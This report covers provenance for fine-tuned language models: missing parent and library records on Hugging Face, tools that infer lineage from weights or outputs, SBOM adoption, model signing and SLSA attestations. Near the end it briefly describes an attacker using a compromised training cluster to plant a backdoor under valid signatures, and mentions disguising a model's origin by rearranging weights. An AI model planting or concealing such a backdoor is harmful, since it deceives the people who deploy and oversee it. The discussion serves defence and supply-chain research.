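To find out how many links were missing, the researchers checked 378 models by hand, sampled from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Of the 177 that declared a parent, 172 (97.2%) named the correct one. Of the 201 that declared none, 79 had one. Correct links covered 172 of the 251 derived models, or 68.5%. Even Google's gemma-2b-it didn't link to the model it was fine-tuned from.

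A declared parent is usually correct, but a blank field doesn't show that a model has no parent. Nearly four in ten of the popular models with a blank field had one, and the share may well be higher among models that few people download.

### Predicting the missing fields

Some models are published with the name of their parent but not the step that produced them. Ajibode and colleagues studied this gap in 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. They took each model's parent from the _name_or_path entry in config.json or, failing that, from the model card's header. They found an entry for 93% of the models, but many entries were temporary folders on someone's computer, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x". After matching the names to models in their collection and keeping one parent per model, they had parents for 141,669 models, or about 45%. Some of these may be wrong,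 because a developer who copies a sibling model's configuration file also copies its parent entry.

The step was missing for 52.7% of the models and the licence for 59.6%. The researchers built SemFin to predict these and three other fields. It uses the repository's tags and the names, but not the values, of the settings in config.json, leaving out settings that most models share. A setting called quantization_config.bits, for example, is a strong hint that someone quantised the model. A separate classifier for each field, trained on labelled examples, then chooses the most likely value.

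They tested SemFin on 16,579 unseen models, along with two simpler methods from earlier work by Horwitz and colleagues. One copies the most common value among a model's nearest relatives in the graph, and the other copies the most common value among other children of the same parent. The first gave no prediction for 7.5% of the models and the second for 16.6%, and the table gives their accuracy on the rest.

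| Field | SemFin | Copying from nearest relatives | Copying from siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type (the network's architecture) | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Library | 94.5% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Task ("pipeline tag") | 91.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Step ("reuse method") | 83.2% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% | 65.3% |

The highest scores are for model type and library name, which least need predicting because every model in the collection already had its type in config.json and 98.3% had a library name. The two fields that uploaders often leave blank have the lowest scores.

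A value that the tool predicts and fills in automatically is still a guess. The correct answers for the step came from keywords such as "gguf", "lora" and "merged" in the models' files, tags and names, so 83.2% measures agreement with those keywords, not with what the developers did. The test also used only models with all five fields filled in, which may be easier to predict than models with gaps.

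The library prediction doesn't help with build dependencies. Ajibode and colleagues call the field the "training library", but they took it from library_name, so even a correct prediction gives only the name of the loading software, without a version. SemFin discards the transformers_version entry as administrative information, and it couldn't have used the version number anyway because it ignores the values of settings.

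Including the predicted steps raised the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788, about a fourfold increase. The paper's abstract gives the expansion as 75.9%, but that is the share of the final total that had previously been untraceable. The earlier count had left out links whose step was unknown. SemFin predicted those steps but found no new parent models.

Long chains are less reliable than single steps. If the errors are independent, two predicted steps in a row are both right about 69% of the time. Predictions of rare steps also look doubtful. The number of models in chains that consist only of pruning went from 91 to 3,493, perhaps because the researchers tuned their classifiers for rare categories. They also reduced each merged model to its most-downloaded parent, which would drop 64 of the 65 parents in the earlier example.

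### Finding a parent from the weights

If nobody recorded a model's parent, it may still be possible to identify it from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares weights in this way without downloading the whole model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100–300 MB, always from the same positions, and compares these samples with stored samples from 37 base models.

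The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if two lists of numbers follow the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The tool also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer and some smaller sets of numbers. Finally, it compares a mathematical summary of each sampled layer that still works when a model has been disguised in certain ways.

The test used eight candidate parents and real models whose publishers had documented the parent. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 scored models and found no matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The researchers interpret this as "no errors at this scale". With so few cases, the false-match rate could still be nearly 3% and the miss rate about 20%.

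The threshold for a match is set high because a false match amounts to an accusation. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Similar weights are evidence of shared descent, but they don't show who did what.

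The method also works on quantised files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape, so the tool could probably identify the base of the stranger's file even with a blank card. The company's part would be harder to identify, because rounding to 4 bits can look just like light fine-tuning. Closely related bases are also hard to separate. Some models match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B about equally well, and the tool then reports a tie, so an adapter's owner may not be able to find out which version they used.

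For merges, the same samples can reveal the recipe. Most merging methods calculate each new weight as a weighted sum of the parents' weights. If *y* is the sample from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the parents' samples, then

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …

where the proportions α add up to 1. Parents fine-tuned from the same base are nearly identical, so solving this directly gives mostly noise. But because the proportions add up to 1, the sample from the shared base, *x*₀, can be subtracted throughout:

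*y* − *x*₀ ≈ α₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + α₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

Each bracket now contains only what one parent's fine-tuning changed, and those changes usually differ enough to tell the parents apart. The publisher of a merge called Monarch-7B listed its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the researchers left out the true parent of another model, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

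Weight comparison can't detect distillation, because a student shares no weights with its teacher. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone can also hide a model's origin from most of the comparisons by rearranging its weights in a way that doesn't change its answers.

Other methods draw finer distinctions. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses weights to separate unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a shared base, then looks for differences within the last group. An earlier method by Yu and colleagues needed the fine-tuning data. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out that people who misuse a model are unlikely to provide that data.

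### Finding a parent from the outputs

Some methods don't need the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each successive token of a text. A model becomes unusually good at predicting the examples it trained on, and its descendants inherit some of this ability, so comparing several models can show which came first. The researchers tested the method on 25 family trees. It works best with texts from the fine-tuning data, which outsiders often don't have, but the researchers also tested it on other texts.

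Output comparison might also detect distillation, since a student model learns to answer like its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to add such a method to their tool but would label it experimental. Two models can give similar answers because they were trained on similar data, so this method could lead to false accusations.

### Whether library versions can be recovered too

These methods try to identify a model's parent, its family, or the share each model contributed to a merge. None of them identifies library versions, which seem much harder to find. A parent affects nearly every weight in its child, and its files are often public, so the two can be compared. An ordinary library update probably changes the weights no more than repeating the same training run would.

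Even a serious bug would be hard to recognise from outside. Unsloth compared training runs to look for the gradient accumulation error. To do the same with the support-desk model, an outsider would need the company's private conversations and training settings, and would have to repeat the run with each suspect library release.

Quantisation is more promising because it is repeatable and the input here is public. Someone could convert the company's merged model with a series of llama.cpp releases, apply the Q4_K_M setting recorded in the stranger's file, and compare the resulting weights with those in the file. Exact matches would narrow down the release, though perhaps only to a range of several months, since many releases don't change the quantisation code. If the stranger used an importance matrix, the tester would need that file too.

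## Why the build record is missing

It takes an uploader a few seconds to record which llama.cpp release they used to quantise a model. Without that record, someone else may have to quantise the same model with dozens of releases to identify the version. There are seven plausible explanations for why uploaders leave such details out, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
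|---|---|
| Nothing breaks without the record, so no tool insists on it | Fields needed for loading are nearly always filled, and optional ones are often empty |
| No format gives the record an agreed place | Records appear once a standard provides a place |
| Conversion and re-uploading remove it | Adapters have records more often than merged or quantised models |
| Uploading is voluntary and documentation is unpaid | Publishers blame lack of time, and those with paid staff document more |
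| Builders don't know what software they used | Even builders who try to keep a record leave gaps |
| Publishers withhold it | Companies record less than hobbyists |
| Few users or buyers ask | Publishers record more when a customer wants it |

### Required and optional fields

The evidence fits the first prediction well. Loading a model depends on config.json, and Ajibode and colleagues found 68 structural settings in that file that persisted across the models in their SemFin study. The licence and reuse-step fields, which loading doesn't need, were each blank for more than half of those models.

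Software also fills in some fields that loading doesn't need, such as transformers_version. So a better explanation is that a field gets filled if software requires it or writes it automatically.

Maven Central, a Java registry, requires developers to supply source code, documentation, checksums and signatures with each packaged release, but SBOMs are optional. In *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,445,910 releases and found SBOMs with 7,290 of them, or 0.5%. Free plugins can generate the file, so the work involved is probably only a small part of why so few releases include one.

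### A place for the record

Model builders knew little about formats for this information in 2023. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2023) collected 150 valid survey responses for *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*. Of the 20 respondents who worked in AI and machine learning, none knew of a bill-of-materials format for models or datasets, and 17 knew of no tool for generating an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

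Formats for recording this information now exist, but having them doesn't seem to be enough. SPDX, one of the two main SBOM standards, added sections for AI models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the working group narrowed 103 candidate fields to 36 and put off fields for configuration and deployment because they were hard to capture. Two years after the SPDX release, Erfan and colleagues found the training-information field empty in all 97,940 of their bills, though this may be partly due to their tool.

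In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Friedman and Leiserson describe the gap as a missing "specification layer". Governments have set broad goals and the data formats can hold many kinds of detail, but nobody has agreed on the minimum that every AI bill of materials (AIBOM) must contain. As a result, customers struggle to ask for anything specific and toolmakers don't know what to build.

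Their starting list has 21 fields, covering the names, versions, licences, suppliers and lineage of models and datasets, but none for a training library. The memo also proposes a full SBOM for every AI system, but its examples are programs that help run the system, such as agent infrastructure. Its draft contract wording covers components "incorporated into or configured as part of" an AI system, and TRL is neither once training ends. Even if policymakers adopted the proposal as written, the support-desk company could probably comply without mentioning TRL.

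The lack of an agreed place for build records also makes existing ones harder to find. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with SemFin, reports a survey from April and May 2026, answered by 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use such models in their software. Of the publishers, 67.5% put training configurations in the README, while 42% of the users expected them in a separate configuration file. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey. Some records that users consider missing are probably somewhere they didn't look.

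### What publishers give as their reasons

The same survey asked publishers how often various obstacles stopped them from documenting a model fully. The percentages suggest that 39 of the 50 answered this question.

| Barrier | Always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity of capturing all details | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
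| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 17.9% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% |
| Dataset details are proprietary | 12.8% |
| Tools don't support documentation well enough | 12.8% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |
| Base model details are proprietary | 10.3% |

Lack of time is the most common reason by a wide margin, as the unpaid-work explanation predicts. Only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models. The true share is probably lower, because people who answer a survey about documentation are likely to care about it more than most. The researchers found public email addresses for only 5,981 of 90,351 contributors, and about 7% of the publishers they wrote to replied.

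Interviews also suggest that paid help makes a difference to documentation. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One said that the organisation's ethics team helped write the section on bias and risks, the only part developers didn't write themselves. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners in 2022 and 2023. One, an engineer at a start-up, said that "we usually deprioritize documentation" and described spending a lot of time explaining things to people afterwards.

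Lack of time explains missing bias tests better than it explains missing library versions, because a section on bias can take weeks of testing, while listing the installed packages takes one command. Uploaders who use the standard training programs don't even need the command, since those programs write a short version list into the card. The question in their case is why the list later disappears.

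Surveys like this one also can't detect when build records are missing because nothing breaks without them. A publisher who never noticed that the TRL version was missing can't explain why they left it out.

### What builders know about their own software

The second most common barrier was technical complexity, which supports the idea that builders don't know what went into their models. One publisher in the survey said that tracking every data source and library was "like trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". That is a fair description of the full set of transitive packages, spread over the layers of a container image, but much less so of the nine items on the support-desk company's short list.

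Most builders could probably produce a partial record. More than half of the open language models that Liu and colleagues examined had a dependency file in their GitHub code. These files may not give exact versions, but they show that the builders knew which main packages they used and stored the list with the code rather than the weights.

Builders know far less about models they got from someone else. Another publisher in the survey said, "we often don't even know what is in the base models". Rajbahadur and colleagues report that, in a trial at a multinational software company, web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's could fill in 40% of the AIBOM fields for third-party models. Someone would have to find the rest by hand or leave it blank.

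It is unclear whether builders' own records have serious gaps. A company that keeps its old container images could check by comparing each published version list with the image used for training, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### What conversion can account for

Merging and conversion remove records, as they did for the support-desk model, but nobody has measured how often a record existed in the first place.

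Chen and colleagues' counts imply that roughly 114,000 models with a declared parent were quantised or merged, or 6% of all public models on Hugging Face at the time. The true number is higher, because many quantised models have no declared parent and the site may label an adapter folded into its base as a fine-tune. Even if the number were several times higher, conversion would not explain most of the missing records. It could still matter a great deal to people who run models on laptops, who are more likely than most to download quantised files.

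Nobody has yet published a comparison of model cards that would test whether adapters have records more often than merged and quantised models.

### Secrecy

Some publishers withhold information, mostly about data. Some developers told Tang and colleagues that they had trained on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble if they described it in detail. One worried that competitors would use a released dataset to build a rival product, and another needed a vice-president's approval to publish a dataset. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, who recommend keeping those fields in an AIBOM anyway and marking them as "known unknowns" so customers can see what the supplier hasn't disclosed.

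On average, commercial reasons ranked near the bottom of the survey's list of barriers, but four of the 39 publishers said competitive concerns always stopped them from sharing information. Another 32 said this happened rarely or never. The survey included only people who had published a model, so it provides little evidence about companies that publish none.

Library versions are much less valuable to a competitor than a dataset, but they could help an attacker. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes fears that SBOMs will leak security-critical information. The people Stalnaker and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea that hiding a list of components keeps software safe.

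Nobody has tested whether companies record fewer library versions than hobbyists, and the result would be hard to interpret. A hobbyist who uploads straight from Transformers gets a version list automatically. A company is more likely to write its own model card from scratch, which drops the list even if nobody meant to hide it. Companies could therefore record fewer versions, as the secrecy explanation predicts, even if the cause was how they present their cards.

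### Who asks for it

Users say they want better documentation but seldom list dependencies as a main concern. When Ajibode and colleagues asked 95 users for their three main concerns about reusing models, 31.6% chose incomplete documentation, 25.3% lack of reproducibility, and only 6.3% hidden or undocumented upstream models. Yet the same users ranked a rule requiring publishers to declare parent models and training dependencies among the three most useful reforms.

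Users put little pressure on publishers to fill gaps in their documentation. When a detail is missing, users typically search elsewhere, run their own tests or switch to another model. One developer who had documented ethical considerations at length told Tang and colleagues that nobody ever commented on the section about bias and limitations. Another said that users skip the model card and ask for recommendations on the chat service Discord.

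*Learning From the Best* (2026) found that models with many downloads have longer cards, with a median of 451 words compared with 230–240 for unpopular models. Documentation might attract users, but large organisations are also likely to have both more users and more people to write cards.

One developer in the interviews tests models much more thoroughly for paying customers than for open release. This supports the prediction about demand, but it is a single case and concerns test results, not records of the libraries used.

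Friedman and Leiserson conclude that the incentives for AIBOMs "remain immature" and propose working on supply and demand together. A group of developers, buyers and government agencies would agree on the minimum contents, while buyers would start by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. Without demand, they fear, the group's work would become an academic exercise. If buyers required AIBOMs before anyone had agreed what they were, suppliers would have to satisfy many incompatible requests. An internal inventory would help with the search for a bad library release if customers asked about build software as well as the finished system's components.

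### How ordinary software got its SBOMs

SBOMs had much the same problem earlier. Tools for generating them existed by 2014, but hardly anyone on Maven Central published one until 2022. The table shows how many releases in Gamage and colleagues' sample had an SBOM.

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to 30 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 17 | 1,384 | 2,575 | 3,306 |

Five of the seven in 2020 came from projects that make SBOM tools.

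In May 2021 a US executive order required companies that sell software to the federal government to supply SBOMs. Gamage and colleagues credit the order with much of the increase, and the timing fits. In July the US telecommunications agency NTIA published a short list of minimum elements for SBOMs, which Friedman and Leiserson credit with giving toolmakers and buyers a common target. (Friedman led SBOM work in the US government, so he is partly assessing his own project.) In December the Log4Shell flaw showed thousands of companies why they might want an inventory. Because all three events happened in the same year, yearly counts can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

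The increase was also small, and in 2024 only 1.9% of the sampled releases had an SBOM. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that 0.56% of GitHub repositories had SBOMs that served a policy, such as managing licences or vulnerabilities. A Linux Foundation survey of 400 organisations had estimated that 78% would be using SBOMs by 2022. Companies can use SBOMs without publishing them, but these intentions were a poor guide to what a downloader would find. According to a study summarised in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), only 46% of projects that used SBOM generators published the resulting SBOMs.

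Automatic generation worked better than persuasion. One plugin for the Maven build tool generated 13,527 of the 13,687 CycloneDX SBOMs that Gamage and colleagues collected. GitHub also generates an SBOM for any repository whose owner has switched on its dependency graph. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes et al., 2026) examined 10,000 of these and found component names, identifiers and dependency relationships in most, but none met NTIA's full minimum because supplier names were missing.

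A model hub can't identify dependencies the way GitHub does, because GitHub reads manifests and lockfiles that developers already keep for their own use, and a repository of weights has neither. Only the training program can collect the equivalent information automatically, and some respondents told Stalnaker and colleagues that machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch should collect it.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found only 24 models on all of GitHub with an explicit model card. On Hugging Face, where libraries often write the card by default, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. The two sites aren't directly comparable, but such defaults seem to be much better at producing a card than at producing a complete one.

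Legal pressure has similar limits. People at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) said that some companies "greenwash" their SBOMs to make their software look free of security problems. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reports that organisations may still treat SBOMs as compliance checkboxes and that customers aren't yet using them. One person interviewed by Stalnaker and colleagues asked what a large company would do if all its suppliers began sending accurate SBOMs tomorrow.

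Buyers also put pressure mainly on companies that sell finished products, and the open-source projects those companies build on have little reason to respond. The problem is worse for models, because a customer could demand a build record from the support-desk company, but the stranger who quantised the model has no customers or contract that would oblige them to provide one.

### Ranking the explanations

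For library versions in models on public hubs, the explanations rank roughly as follows, from most to least important:

1. Nothing breaks without the record. Confidence is high, because the pattern of filled and empty fields fits and Maven Central shows the same pattern.
2. Few users or buyers ask. Confidence is moderate. SBOMs became more common after a large buyer required them, but other events that year could explain part of the rise.
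3. Uploading is voluntary and documentation is unpaid. Confidence is high that this limits documentation in general, but only moderate for library versions, which software can record by itself.
4. No format gives the record an agreed place. Confidence is moderate. SBOM formats existed for years before many people published SBOMs, so a place alone does little, but without one, records are hard to search or carry over to a new file.
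5. Conversion and re-uploading remove it. This certainly happens, but nobody knows how often.
6. Builders don't know what they used. This is probably a minor cause for the main libraries and a larger one for drivers, transitive packages and other people's base models.
7. Publishers withhold it. Confidence in this low position is weak, because nobody has compared companies with hobbyists. For the largest commercial developers, secrecy could easily come first.

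The order of the middle four explanations is a judgement that one good study could overturn. The surveys are small and mostly about documentation in general. The explanations also overlap. If users asked for library versions, toolmakers would have a reason to write them into the weights file, where they could survive a merge. The order can also be quite different for a particular file. In the stranger's 4-bit model, conversion is probably the main reason the TRL version is missing, since TRL would have written it into the adapter's card.

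## Signed files and attested build records

Even if the stranger's model card named a TRL release, the person with the laptop would still have to decide whether to believe it. The stranger never saw the company's training run, the company might have copied the number from a requirements file, and anyone who got into either account could have edited the card since. Hashes, signatures and attestations can each settle part of the question, but people often assume that one of them proves something only another can.

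### Four claims about one file

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A matching hash | Who made the file |
| This party released it | A signature | Whether that party trained the model, and how |
| This process produced it | An attestation | Whether the signer was honest, or was deceived |
| The process was sound | None of the above | – |

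If the company publishes a hash (such as SHA-256) of its merged weights, a downloader can compare it with the hash of their own copy. This check is useful only if the downloader got the published hash from somewhere an intruder couldn't edit, or saved it before any tampering.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. The signer need not be the person who trained the model, though. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that signing protects ownership, because nobody can pass off a model as a company's own if that company signs everything it releases. That protects the company's name if users check signatures,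 but it doesn't stop a stranger from removing the signature and publishing the company's weights as their own work.

An attestation is a signed statement that a given process produced a given file. In CoSAI's general form, identity A states that process P produced model X from inputs I. Readers decide whether they trust A and check the signature before relying on the contents. If A turns out to have lied, they can stop believing A's other statements too.

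An accurate attestation of the company's September 2024 training run would list a Transformers release that contained the gradient accumulation error. The signature would be valid, but the model would still have been trained with the bug. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing tools, adds that the guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

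### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard signature format for models in June 2025. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that one signature covers a whole set of related files, such as the weights, configuration and tokeniser. If publishers signed each file separately, a downloader would have to check many signatures and could end up with genuine weights from one version and a genuine tokeniser from another.

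Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the reference tool, which signs a model in four steps:

1. It computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, leaving out version-control files. It can also divide very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in an in-toto statement. in-toto is a format for signed claims about how people made a piece of software. Each statement has a subject (the files) and a predicate (the claim about them), and here the predicate's type marks the statement as a model signature.
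3. It wraps the statement in an envelope and signs it.
4. It saves the envelope, with the material needed to check it, as a separate file, for example model.sig. The model's own files don't change.

Publishers can sign with a key or certificate they already manage, but by default the tool uses Sigstore, a set of signing services. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity, so there is no long-term key to steal. Sigstore then records the signing event in a public log that only accepts new entries. Signers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

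To verify a model signed this way, the downloader enters the identity they expect and its login provider. The tool checks that this identity made the signature, looks for proof that the log contains the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Entering the identity is probably the step most likely to go wrong. A model signed from an unknown email address passes every check if the downloader types in that address, so they have to learn which identity the company uses from somewhere other than the model's page.

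The company's signature on the merged model doesn't cover the 4-bit file that the person with the laptop downloads, because conversion produces a new file whose hash isn't in the signed list. The stranger could verify the company's signature before converting the model, then sign the 4-bit file. CoSAI recommends that publishers of derived models also link their signatures to those of the original models, a practice it places at the second of three maturity levels. Without that link, a downloader can confirm only that the file came from the stranger.

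If the company signs the whole model folder and later accepts a correction to the model card's header, the signature check will fail even though the weights haven't changed. The company would have to sign the folder again or leave the card out of the signature.

The format has an optional section for extra fields, which Maruseac and colleagues described as awaiting support. They suggested it might hold training data sources, the model's version, the hardware and compliance attributes, but didn't mention libraries. The company can already record its libraries by adding its lockfile to the folder before signing, because the signature covers every file there. A downloader could then confirm that the company released that lockfile with those weights and that nobody has edited it since, but would still have to rely on the company for its accuracy.

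### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature covers a model from its release onwards. CoSAI points out that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signed statements at both points.

OpenSSF and Google's open-source security team have also tried automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype, uploaders use their usual tools and the signing happens in the background. This is probably the only approach that would reach hobbyists, for the same reason that automatic model cards reach them. Version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, released in October 2025, is still labeled "alpha". The fourteen-entry folder for Meta's Llama model contains no signature file.

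Signing does not fully remove the risk from a malicious or compromised hub, though CoSAI writes that the risk is "completely eliminated". People who don't check signatures get no protection. Those who do could still accept an old version from the hub if its signature is genuine and they don't know which version is current.

### A signed record of a training run

A model signature identifies the files but doesn't describe how they were built. SLSA, the supply-chain security framework, has a predicate called provenance that describes the build. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean notes that a model signature, SLSA provenance and an SBOM can all be in-toto statements, each with a different predicate.

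The current version, SLSA 1.2, dates from November 2025. It is compatible with version 1.1, and its main addition concerns how developers write and review source code (SLSA, 2025). The specification recommends its provenance format but does not require it. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes the format's main parts, and the table shows them for the run that trained the support-desk adapter.

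| Part of the statement | Entry for the adapter |
|---|---|
| Subject | The adapter's weights file and its hash |
| Build type | A label for "LoRA fine-tuning with TRL", which tells readers how to interpret the rest |
| External parameters (set by the user) | The training script's commit, the learning rate, the gradient accumulation setting |
| Internal parameters (set by the platform) | The type of GPU that the platform assigned |
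| Resolved dependencies | The base model at an exact commit, the hash of the filtered conversations, PyTorch 2.4.1, Transformers 4.45.0, PEFT, TRL, the GPU driver |
| Run details | The identity of the builder, meaning the system that ran the job, and an identifier for this run |

The PyTorch version belongs in the resolved dependencies. The entry could be `pkg:pypi/torch@2.4.1`, a standard way of naming a package and its version, with the hash of the package file the installer fetched. Someone checking for the accumulation error would find both the Transformers release and the accumulation setting in one signed document.

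In practice the builder may list much less. The documentation for in-toto's Go library, *package v1*, defines resolved dependencies as the artefacts needed at build time and describes the list's completeness as "best effort". The company trained inside a container, so its builder could reasonably list one entry, the hash of the container image. Only someone who still has the image can work out the exact PyTorch version from that hash, and an organisation searching 400 models for a bad release would have to find and open every image. The hash also wouldn't cover the GPU driver.

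A working draft from SLSA goes further, proposing a separate signed statement each time an organisation brings in a package from outside. The statement would record who fetched the package, on which platform and from which source. Such a record would probably have shown that the installer fetched torchtriton, the package that impersonated one of PyTorch's own, from the public index instead of PyTorch's server.

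The accuracy of the whole statement depends on the builder. If an engineer's script writes the list and signs it with the engineer's key, the result is just the engineer's own signed declaration. It is more trustworthy if the signer is a platform that the engineer can't alter. The project behind the signing tool has a separate effort, "SLSA for ML", that generates provenance for models using GitHub's or Google Cloud's build services. That doesn't help a company that trains on GPUs in its own office.

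### Systems that write the record during training

Researchers have built systems that create the record while the model trains. Erfan and colleagues describe four of them. The last column of the table is an inference from each system's design.

| System | What it records | How it protects the record | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Datasets, model metadata, environment details and hashes, as an AI bill of materials | Signatures and in-toto attestations | The platform that runs the training and holds the key |
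| Atlas | Provenance over the model's life cycle | Trusted execution environments and public logs | The chip maker, the protected code and the log |
| Laminator | "Property cards", which are checkable statements about a model | Attestation by hardware | The chip maker and the program that measures the property |
| AICert | Training configuration, dataset hashes and the model's outputs | Proofs anchored in hardware | The hardware maker and the software it measured |

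A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrator. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there.

AIBoMGen comes closest to supplying the missing list of libraries, since it records details of the environment. A recorder that runs alongside training can read the library versions installed on the machine. But readers of the record have to trust the platform's operator, and the hardware-based systems exist largely to reduce the need for that trust.

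Hashing adds little time in these designs. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the company's 16 GB of merged weights takes 16 seconds, while a typical fine-tuning run takes hours. Protected hardware is the harder part. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, attestation of this kind doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. Training an adapter on one GPU is a much smaller job, so the support-desk company could probably use such a system long before the developer of its base model could.

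In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is not a standard, Sharif points out that signing a model's files covers neither the training data nor the model's answers. The draft proposes one signed chain from the data to each output. Such a chain would at least let the user with odd refund answers prove which version of which model had produced them.

### Why nobody can check the record by rebuilding

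With reproducible builds, an outsider can rebuild a program and treat a different hash as a sign of tampering. This check fails for training, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Libraries can also choose between several routines for the same operation. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these small differences compound over millions of training steps.

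Repeating an honest training run therefore normally gives a different hash, and so does repeating a sabotaged one, so a mismatch is no evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger. The cluster signs the usual attestation, every signature is valid, and nobody can expose the backdoor by retraining and comparing hashes. In their view, SLSA and in-toto move this gap rather than close it, from trusting the file to trusting whoever attests to it. They say something similar has already happened with an ordinary package, LiteLLM, where the attackers behind the first compromise used its legitimate release system, which would have given the malicious version valid signatures.

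Examining the weights doesn't settle the matter either. Google (2023) compares it to looking for malware by reverse-engineering a finished program.

Small training jobs can sometimes be repeated exactly. Coakley and colleagues made the training of their three small models repeatable on a given machine and container, except in the runs affected by the cuDNN fault. The company might manage the same with its adapter if it used the same model of GPU, the same container and settings that force a fixed order of calculation. A match would be good evidence that the recorded inputs produced the file, though a mismatch would prove nothing. A match would not show that the inputs were clean, because if the container held a backdoored package, the rerun could reproduce the poisoned weights bit for bit.

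### Three partial substitutes

Cesarano and Monperrus consider it most practical to separate the repeatable steps from the training step, check the repeatable ones by hash, and rely on attestation only for training. For the support-desk model, that would look like this:

| Step | Can somebody repeat it and compare? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the conversations | Yes | The original conversations and the script |
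| Training the adapter | Rarely | An attestation instead |
| Merging | Probably | The base model, the adapter and the same software |
| Conversion and quantisation | Yes | The merged model, the llama.cpp release, the settings and any importance matrix |

Outsiders can attempt only the last row, because the company kept its conversations and its adapter private. They should compare the weights inside the files as well as the whole-file hashes, because renaming the importance matrix, for example, would change the hash but not the weights.

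This method reduces what a reader has to take on trust, but the reader must still trust the training step, where the build libraries are mainly used. The gradient accumulation error occurred in that step, and any tampering by a malicious training package would occur there too.

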